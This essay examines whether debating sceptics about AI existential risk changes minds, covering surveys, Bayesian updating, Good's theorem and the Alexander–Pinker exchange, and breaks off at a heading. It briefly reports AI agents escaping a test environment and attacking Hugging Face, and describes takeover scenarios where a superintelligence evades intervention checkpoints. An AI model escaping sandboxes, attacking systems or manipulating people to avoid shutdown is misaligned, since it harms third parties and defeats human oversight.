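# Debating critics about AI risk: whether it changes minds, and the danger of being persuaded wrongly

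## The disagreement about AI risk and how a change of mind is measured

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and how probable that is. An *advocate* argues that the risk is serious, while a *sceptic* thinks it is very small, very distant or badly argued for. Surveys define the catastrophe in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

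Advocates also disagree about whether to argue openly with sceptics. Some hold that debate changes minds and exposes advocates' own mistakes. Others object that public debate rewards performance. Another worry is that persuasiveness is often a poor guide to truth, so listeners can become alarmed without good reason or give up a concern that the evidence supports. Judging between these views requires knowing what advocates and sceptics believe, where they disagree, and how to tell whether someone has changed their mind.

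### What advocates and sceptics claim

Most advocates fear that people will lose control of AI. Companies already let AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, and advocates expect later systems to surpass human abilities while pursuing goals that nobody intended. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome.

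Sceptics dispute the claim on different grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and that otherwise it resembles a religious argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, considered one route to extinction, a virus designed by an AI system. He thinks the attempt would probably fail, because assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and a single error ruins the result. Someone could accept Xing's point and still worry about other routes, whereas Khlaaf's objection applies to all of them.

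Expert estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

### The spread of expert opinion

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled them since 2016. It collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake.

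The main question asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

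These figures do not describe the whole field. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, the survey's authors think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Someone who gives a high probability may still worry more about something else. Portfolio compares the survey with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words.

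Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" covered losses above 100 billion dollars or more than a million deaths, both far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked its panel in the late spring of 2026 about a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In the institute's earlier tournament on extinction by 2100, AI experts typically gave 3% and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters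 disagree about AI risk*.

Cybernews, a technology publication, ran a smaller and more recent poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. "Major risk" is vague, and a probability of extinction can't be inferred from it.

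### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides might be this far apart because they use words differently, accept different facts, expect different futures or want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which by analysing episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme. They used language models to break each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated premises, and to label each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other outright.

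The models searched the contradictory pairs for "root" disagreements, meaning those that do not depend on another disagreement in the same pair. If people disagreed at random, each type of root disagreement would appear about as often as speakers used that type of premise, but the analysis did not find this pattern.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises used |
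|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Guests often mentioned present facts but disputed them comparatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both appeared on the programme, are an example. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI much as a spam filter does, and that knowledge spreads too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, even as it rewrites itself, with no second chance after the first failure. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will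 improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Either question might be a *crux*, a question on which a changed answer would also change a person's view of the main dispute. A root disagreement identified in a transcript may not be a crux. For example, if LeCun came to expect sudden progress but still thought the risk negligible, the speed of progress would not be a crux for him.

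The method is limited because one podcast host chose the guests and most of the paired speakers never answered each other. A real exchange might resolve some of the contradictions. People may also give reasons in public that differ from the ones that persuade them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservation about 196, which gives some reassurance about the extraction but doesn't show that the speakers were candid. Other work has produced similar findings. 80,000 Hours reports that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while worried experts expect abrupt shifts. Field found that experts cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

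If this is roughly right, an advocate who recites facts about present systems will mostly tell sceptics things they already accept. Koçak and colleagues expect disagreements about forecasts to shrink as events unfold and disagreements about causes to shrink through research and critical tests, but both processes take longer than a single debate.

### Forms of engagement

Advocates and sceptics meet in settings that differ in who is listening and how embarrassing it is to concede a point. In a *stage debate*, the speakers address an audience, which often votes, and a concession looks like defeat. A *written exchange* gives each side time to check claims and leaves a record that others can inspect. In a *private conversation*, there is no audience and conceding is much less embarrassing, but outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts of what happened.

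Other formats give the argument more structure. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. In a *forecasting tournament*, participants give probabilities, can read one another's reasons and revise, and are scored on any questions that events later settle. A *prize for critics* pays for the best objections to a position. It can attract people who would otherwise not bother, but the sponsor usually picks the judges.

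### Updates, odds and likelihood ratios

An *update* is a change in the probability a person gives to a claim after encountering an argument or evidence. Updates are easier to compare when expressed in *odds*. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

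Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of an advanced AI system this century. She then learns that in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. If she thinks such an incident is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability rises from 20% to about 43%. Her neighbour hears the same news but attributes the incident to a badly built test, which he thinks is about equally probable either way. His likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and his probability hardly changes. They agree on the facts of the incident but disagree about what it indicates, which is the pattern that Koçak and colleagues found on the podcast.

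Percentage points can also be misleading when probabilities are low. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are less than three points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about eight. Evidence strong enough to raise 0.38% to 3% would raise the listener's 20% to 67%.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Before-and-after votes are the simplest measure. An audience votes on a motion, hears the debate and votes again. The result is quick and easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much each person's view changed. Someone whose confidence in the motion rises from 45% to 55% may switch sides, while someone who goes from 1% to 20% may not. A vote taken right after the debate also doesn't show whether the change lasts.

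Stated probabilities show changes of mind that a vote misses, but they look more precise than they are. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a prominent advocate, said a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. In the same interview, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

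The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace and her co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's whole framing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The 2024 results give the survey some support on this point, since the average over three wordings (18.2%) almost matched the average for the main question, though consistent answers can still be far from the truth.

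People may also borrow their estimates from others. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and warned that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls. People read those polls too, so someone who says 10% after a debate may have adopted a respectable figure without following the argument for it.

Later behaviour is harder to fake, since changing jobs takes more effort than changing a number. But it is a poor guide to belief when people with similar fears act in opposite ways, and a researcher who counted resignations as changes of mind would miss those who stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10% but stays, SMARTmania reports, because he believes his work lowers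 the risk.

Social pressure affects all of these measures. People may hide a change of mind from an audience, an employer or friends, or claim one to please an interviewer. Coxon says that AI executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is the account of one man who had just quit, but if it is even partly right, AI executives' public statements understate their concern. People whose colleagues are mostly worried might instead overstate theirs.

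The lack of a comparison group is a more general problem. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which used different samples, and no debate in between could account for the change. Someone who argued with a group of researchers in 2023 and questioned them again a year later might have attributed to the argument a shift that the news had caused. The remedy is to also question similar people who did not hear the argument. For example, Field gave some of his respondents a neutral article about AI instead of a warning.

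### Four outcomes of a debate

Even a perfect measure of how much a listener's view changed would not show whether it changed in the right direction. That depends on whether the advocate is right, meaning that the evidence as a whole supports a risk about as high as the advocate claims. An advocate who puts the risk at 10% could be right even if no catastrophe ever happens.

| | Listener moves towards the advocate | Listener moves away from the advocate |
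|---|---|---|
| **Advocate is right** | The listener takes on a justified concern | The listener loses a justified concern |
| **Advocate is wrong** | The listener takes on a false alarm | The listener sheds a false alarm |

A vote or survey can show which column of this table a debate belongs in, but not which row. Advocates who count every convert as a success are assuming that the debate belongs in the top row, while sceptics who do the same with doubters are assuming the bottom row.

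A person can change their mind in the right direction but go too far. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, and an eloquent advocate moves a listener from 1% to 40%. The listener ends up worse off, because his odds were about five times too low before the debate and are nearly thirteen times too high after it. The advocate can also overcorrect when she listens to a sceptic, whose good objection can bring her exaggerated estimate down to a sound one or well below it.

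## The case for arguing with critics: they may be right

An advocate can't tell from how strongly she believes her case whether she belongs in the top or bottom row of that table, because mistaken advocates are convinced too. Critics may notice errors she has missed, so people who favour open debate think hearing them is worthwhile even if she expects to keep her view.

### Mill on untested opinions

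The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone who stops others from hearing an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes that he cannot be wrong. Most people admit that they make mistakes but take no precautions against them. They also rely on what "the world" believes, which in practice means their own party, church or class. Advocates whose colleagues all work on AI safety and sceptics whose colleagues all build AI products both have this problem.

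Mill argued that people may act on an opinion if others have been free to refute it and have failed, but that anyone who stops others from trying to refute it loses this justification. He was answering the objection that governments may suppress opinions they believe to be dangerous, just as they levy taxes and fight wars on the basis of opinions that may be wrong, because waiting for certainty would mean never acting. He also denied that a belief could escape challenge by being useful, since people can dispute its usefulness as well. On his view, if an advocate thinks that the exact level of risk hardly matters as long as warnings lead to safer AI, critics should be free to contest that too.

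His second argument supposes that the accepted opinion is true. If nobody challenges it, people keep the words and forget the reasons, and the opinion becomes a "dead dogma". Mathematics is an exception because all the arguments are on one side. On disputed subjects, most of the case for a view consists of answers to rival views, so "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". Mill thought people need to hear the objections from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers.

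Both arguments were against censorship, and an advocate who turns down a debate censors nobody, since the sceptic can still publish. The point about confidence does apply, because an advocate who has never faced a competent critic has less reason to trust her own estimate. This matters more for extinction than for most subjects. Mill thought that people correct their mistakes through both experience and discussion, but nobody can learn from having gone extinct. Smaller accidents provide some experience, and much of the remaining correction has to come from discussion.

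### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave a related idea a mathematical form in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is correct relative to that evidence. Good proved that, for someone who updates correctly, free evidence never lowers a decision's *expected utility*, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

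Write *a* for an act, *e* for a piece of evidence that might turn up, and EU for expected utility. The theorem is then:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a given e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a given e)

On the left, the person learns *e* first and then picks the best act for it. On the right, she commits in advance to a single act, whatever *e* turns out to be. The left side can't be smaller, because she can still choose that same act after learning *e*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax rates for each state separately will raise at least as much total income as one that imposes the same rates everywhere. According to Torsell, the left side is strictly larger unless the same acts are best whatever the evidence is.

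Suppose an advocate is 70% sure that a proposed safety rule would reduce the risk from AI. If she campaigns for the rule, she gains 1 when she is right and loses 1 when she is wrong; if she abstains, she gets 0. Campaigning straight away has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. But she can first show her reasoning to a critic, who finds a flaw with probability 0.6 if she is wrong and 0.1 if she is right.

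| What the critic reports | Probability of this report | Her confidence afterwards | Her best choice | Expected value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.25 | 28% | Abstain | 0 |
| No flaw | 0.75 | 84% | Campaign | 0.68 |

The critic finds a flaw with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. If he does, the probability that her claim is true falls to 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Campaigning would then be worth 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so she abstains. If he finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.63 / 0.75 = 84%, and campaigning is worth 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Consulting him therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51, compared with 0.40 without him.

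Over 100 claims like this one, she would campaign on all of them without the critic and be right 70 times and wrong 30, for a total of 40. The critic talks her out of 18 false claims and 7 true ones. She campaigns on the remaining 75 and is right about 63 and wrong about 12, for a total of 51. Dropping the seven true claims is still a loss, and Ahmed and Salow stress that the theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation.

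A more confident advocate has less to gain from the same critic. If she starts out more than about 86% sure, she will still be above 50% after the critic reports a flaw, so she campaigns either way and gains nothing from the critic. But this calculation uses her own probabilities, so if she is overconfident, she will also underestimate how much she needs the critic.

### What the theorem assumes

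Good's result depends on several assumptions, and debates about AI risk meet some of them better than others.

The theorem assumes that the evidence is free. In the example, the exchange with the critic is worth 0.11 to her, so she should decline if preparing for it would take time or money worth more than that. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common defence of the theorem, that apparent exceptions always involve some hidden cost of learning.

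Listeners fail to update their beliefs correctly in several ways, for instance by forgetting that a speaker has left out the opposing arguments.

**She knows how reliable the critic is.** She needs an accurate idea of how often he is wrong, even if he is wrong often. Suppose he is fluent enough to produce an apparent flaw 60% of the time, whether or not her claim is true, and she trusts him as before. She then abstains from 60% of her campaigns, and her expected value falls from 0.40 to 0.16. She loses more than twice as much by misjudging this critic as she gained from the good one.

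**The theorem assumes that listening changes only the advocate's beliefs.** As Ahmed and Salow explain, it must not affect the facts on which her success depends. A private conversation nearly meets this condition, but a public debate doesn't, because a critic who wins over the audience may defeat the safety rule regardless of what the advocate learns. The theorem therefore supports consulting critics more strongly than debating them in public.

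Some philosophers reject the theorem as a general rule. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. She can buy a 60-cent bet that pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, or the same bet on even. If the hand is at 53 and she looks, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every other position, so she would do better not to look.

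The clock example works only if someone can have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is, which is disputed. Listeners do often leave a debate unsure what they have learned. But the clock misleads every time, and there is no obvious reason to expect critics of AI risk to do the same.

### Whether argument favours the side that is right

The numbers in the example, 0.6 and 0.1, are based on the assumption that criticism succeeds more often against false claims than against true ones. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a broader version of this assumption in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for the side that is right. Violence and rhetoric work equally well for everyone, so a side that relies on them wins only by luck. For example, a health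 agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving film about someone whose cancer came from asbestos.

A critic who finds flaws equally often in true and false claims is using a symmetric weapon. His likelihood ratio is 1, so a listener who knew this would ignore him. Alexander claims that the ratio is well above 1 under strict conditions. Two people must choose to talk directly to each other, respect each other, and each accept that they might be the one who is mistaken. They must also stick to an agreed question, with no audience cheering them on. Even then, he expects slow progress and partial victories.

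Some of his evidence is weak. He published a case against voting for Donald Trump, and several of Trump's supporters wrote that it was the best they had seen, though it had not changed their decision. Two readers who leaned towards Hillary Clinton said the replies had come uncomfortably close to convincing them. These comments suggest people respond to arguments, but a symmetric weapon would also move people in both directions.

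A dispute among political scientists is a better example. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, while Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found the opposite. The four then designed a larger study together, which showed that corrections generally do not backfire. Slate Star Codex presents this as a model for other disputes, but these researchers could settle their question with an experiment. Advocates and sceptics mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, and no experiment available today could show whether people will keep control of AI for the rest of the century.

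Alexander also writes that logic, done properly, can prove only true things, but this holds only if the premises are true. Someone who starts from a false premise about how fast AI will improve can reason perfectly and still reach a false conclusion. If the two sides disagree about that premise, checking the logic won't reveal the mistake.

He expects a small advantage for truth to build up as many people reason separately and their errors cancel out. If 1,000 people each have a 52% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 89% of the time. But if they all read the same few essays and make the same mistakes, the majority will do little better than one person. Many people in the AI-risk debate know each other and read the same authors, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

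Alexander's claim is plausible for patient exchanges about points the participants can check, but much less so for long-range forecasts. Alexander never meant it to cover performances in front of a crowd.

### Advocates who invited debate

Conjecture, an AI company whose staff mostly expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has a standing offer to debate AI risk in public. Anyone can email a proposed topic and platform, though the company doesn't accept every request. Its suggested topics include whether extinction is the default outcome and whether a worldwide halt to superintelligence development is feasible. It argues that public debate filters out weak arguments and forces people either to stay consistent or to change their beliefs when they meet new evidence. As an example, it cites a debate between its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and Joseph Jacks, an investor in open-source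 software.

The terms of Conjecture's offer only partly fit this reasoning. The company prefers live streams and gives priority to people with a large following. This makes sense for a company that wants to reach the public, but the critic most likely to find a mistake in its arguments may have no following. One reader objected that public debates "very rarely converge towards truth", because many claims sound good on stage but fail under careful analysis.

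An earlier project came closer to Alexander's conditions. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* describes how Conjecture hosted conversations among people in the field to find the cruxes of their disagreements, and published them where possible. In one, Leahy talked with Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind. Because the participants worked on AI alignment, they could expose one another's errors but were less likely to question assumptions the whole field shares.

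*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that a leading safety researcher and an outsider who thinks the risk is insubstantial work towards a joint position. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and the forum is a discussion site about how to do the most good.) This would show onlookers where the two sides disagree and help each side see its own blind spots. Another hoped-for benefit is that a respected co-author would make concern about AI look more legitimate. A sceptic might fairly ask whether the project would still count as a success if the concern ended up looking weaker.

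The post admits that the project would fail if either side wrote to win. The project might also stall because both cases rely on thought experiments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", went eight years without reaching agreement in one such project, even though the two sides had experiments.

Commenters raised further problems. One predicted that very few sceptics would be both able to represent their side well and interested in taking part. Another doubted that anyone could speak for all sceptics, since Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, hold different views. A third recalled a 2019 contest for adversarial collaborations, in which coordination took a lot of work and many teams dropped out.

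These objections are all about whether the project is practical, not whether it would mislead people. One commenter proposed mapping the sceptics' published arguments without their help, which would avoid the recruitment problem. But then no sceptic would be there to respond to counterarguments, and Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them. The Forecasting Research Institute did later run an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

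### Why the best critic is hard to find

An advocate who wanted to test her view against sceptical books or papers had few to choose from in early 2025. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that advocates had set out their case in books and academic papers, while critics mostly used interviews, opinion pieces and social media. They named one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and said that hardly any other scholarly work developed the sceptical position systematically.

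Sceptics may have a good case even though they have written less about AI risk. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years writing about it, while someone who considers the idea a fantasy would usually rather work on something else. The literature would probably be lopsided even if the sceptics were right, so the imbalance is only weak evidence against them.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to fill the gap by setting out three popular arguments as explicit premises and conclusions. The premises of the first, which they call the Distraction Argument, are that talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, and turns the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. They find little evidence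 for this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some distraction is possible, but even if the argument fully succeeded, it would not show that extinction is improbable.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human recklessness, malice or poor judgement. Society has good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, so on this view it has little need for separate work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also point out that the argument's first claim becomes trivially true if a sceptic counts every possible mistake as frailty.

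Their last example, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, bears most directly on the probability of a catastrophe. The argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system: they could decline to build it, control the energy and chips it needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. By definition, such a system would far exceed people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets and manipulate public opinion.

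A sceptic could answer that money and persuasion are ways of getting people to help. The system would still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, and any of them might refuse. A sceptic who expects gradual progress, as LeCun does, would also object that the argument starts from a system that already has all these abilities. An advocate who read only the rebuttal might not think of either reply.

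### Restating an opponent fairly

Swoboda and colleagues list the premises, which shows readers where they can object. But they say they care less about "exegetic accuracy" than about a plausible line of thought, and they don't attribute the complete arguments to any particular critic. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their analysis may still be right, but readers get the sceptics' arguments second-hand and together with a refutation, and Mill said people should not learn opposing arguments this way.

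A restatement of a sceptic's view is fair if she accepts it as her own after a chance to correct it. It should keep her conclusion as narrow as she made it. Eric Xing argued that an AI system would probably fail to assemble a deadly virus, and reporting this as a claim that AI can't be dangerous makes it easier to refute. A reply should also address the complaint she made. Heidy Khlaaf wants to know what would disprove the claim that AI threatens humanity. An advocate could answer her by naming an observation that would lower the advocate's own estimate of the risk, but not by describing another way AI might take over.

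The advocate often has to supply a critic's unstated premises to make sense of an argument. She may guess wrongly, so she should ask. She may also be able to improve the argument and so test her own view harder, but she should say that the improvement is hers. For example, she could turn the Distraction Argument into a claim about probability by adding that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Some critics believe that, but others worry about distraction without believing it, and refuting the stronger version would leave their objection unanswered.

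## Public debates: the objection to them and what audience votes show

A public debate reaches many people at once, but live audiences reward quickness and charm, and a claim can take much longer to check than to make. Sharing a platform can also make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one, and speakers may hold a view more firmly after defending it in front of a crowd.

Sceptics have their own complaint about respectability. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists have accepted warnings from AI company staff on the assumption that people who build the technology must know best, while ignoring critics or confining them to a "sceptics box". On this view, the framing is wrong as well as the numbers, so a sceptic who argued on stage for a 1% risk against an advocate's 10% would already have conceded too much.

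### Pinker's refusal to debate Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk, with money at stake. Pinker had doubted predictions of an AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back.

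Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". In his view they reduce a complex issue to two sides, favour put-downs, turn the exchange into a contest for dominance and produce a result that depends on who buys a ticket. He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, so he isn't objecting because he lost. He also asked why anyone would bet on an audience's reaction instead of on predictions that events can settle.

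Alexander agreed that in-person debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking", but said he had not proposed one to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and joked that California law forbade a duel. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and watch him try to defend them.

This is consistent with Alexander's 2017 essay, which recommended arguing without an audience. But his reason for the challenge suggests that a public debate can also make a public figure answer critics he could otherwise ignore. In this case the challenge alone got a reply.

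The letters also let Alexander quote Pinker's past predictions and cite research, which is hard to do live. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger language models would overcome the simple failures of GPT-3, and had written of AI's intelligence in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models passed the tests that had prompted those doubts. Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

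He added the analogy that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though it is unclear whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one. This answers the complaint about a single scale well, but it does less to answer Pinker's point about experiments, since a system could be far more intelligent than any person and still have to wait for a laboratory result.

Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he favoured careful engineering with independent oversight. It is unclear whether the challenge prompted these admissions, but a speaker who needed an audience's votes would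 have had a reason to leave them out.

Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he repeated his objection to competitive debates and attacked *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

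Robbins (2026) judged the contest in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice. She noted that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban, and that they disagree only about what kind of thing the machine is. But her scoring included a second disagreement, over Alexander's odds of 25 to 30%, which Pinker called "moods with decimal points", and she awarded each man a point.

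Pinker and Alexander have had years to reach agreement in writing and have not done so. Aaronson (2022), in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, described email exchanges among a group that included both of them, in which Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Written exchanges are also demanding for readers. Pinker's November essay takes 52 minutes to read, by his publisher's estimate, and most people who might watch a debate will not read it.

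The writer Richard Hanania says private conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson shifted his views "quite a bit" (he published the emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*). But he had already written an article on the diminishing returns to intelligence, and both men were sceptics he happened to know. His views may have shifted because their arguments were good or because he heard mainly one side.

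### Leaving an opponent unanswered

Refusing to debate has a drawback if the opponent speaks anyway, because their claims may go unanswered. *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019), by the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, reports six experiments in which participants followed a discussion where someone rejected well-established science, for example by arguing against vaccination. Only some participants also heard a rebuttal. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes towards the behaviour the science supports and their intentions to adopt it.

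Schmid and Betsch tested two kinds of rebuttal. A *topic rebuttal* gives the facts, such as a vaccine's safety record. A *technique rebuttal* exposes the rhetorical trick, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe when no medical product is. Across the six experiments, the denier did the most damage to attitudes and intentions when nobody answered. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and using both worked no better than using one. They found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among groups they had expected to be vulnerable, such as conservatives in the United States.

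Someone who expects an opponent to be heard anyway therefore has a good reason to turn up. The result doesn't apply when a refusal cancels the event, since the audience then hears neither speaker. Pinker's case was in between. He prevented a stage debate, but Alexander has a large readership of his own, so Pinker answered him in writing.

AI risk resembles vaccination and climate change in that most listeners cannot check the technical evidence, and a confident speaker can make a minority view sound like common sense. But Schmid and Betsch knew which side the evidence supported, so they could count any movement towards the denier as damage. Experts disagree about AI risk, so neither an advocate nor a sceptic can claim to be the scientist in these experiments and treat the other as the denier.

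In debates about AI risk, too, a speaker probably has more influence when nobody replies, whether that speaker is a mistaken advocate or a mistaken sceptic. Rebuttals that criticise an opponent's technique carry over less well. It is fair to tell an audience that an opponent of vaccines demands impossible certainty, because large safety studies exist and he has rejected them. An advocate who said the same about Heidy Khlaaf would be dismissing a reasonable request, because she asks only that claims about extinction be open to disproof.

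The experiments are more relevant to narrow factual claims within the AI debate. If a speaker denied that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an opponent could cite the company's own technical report, but there is no comparable document to cite for the probability of extinction.

### The Munk Debate of 2023

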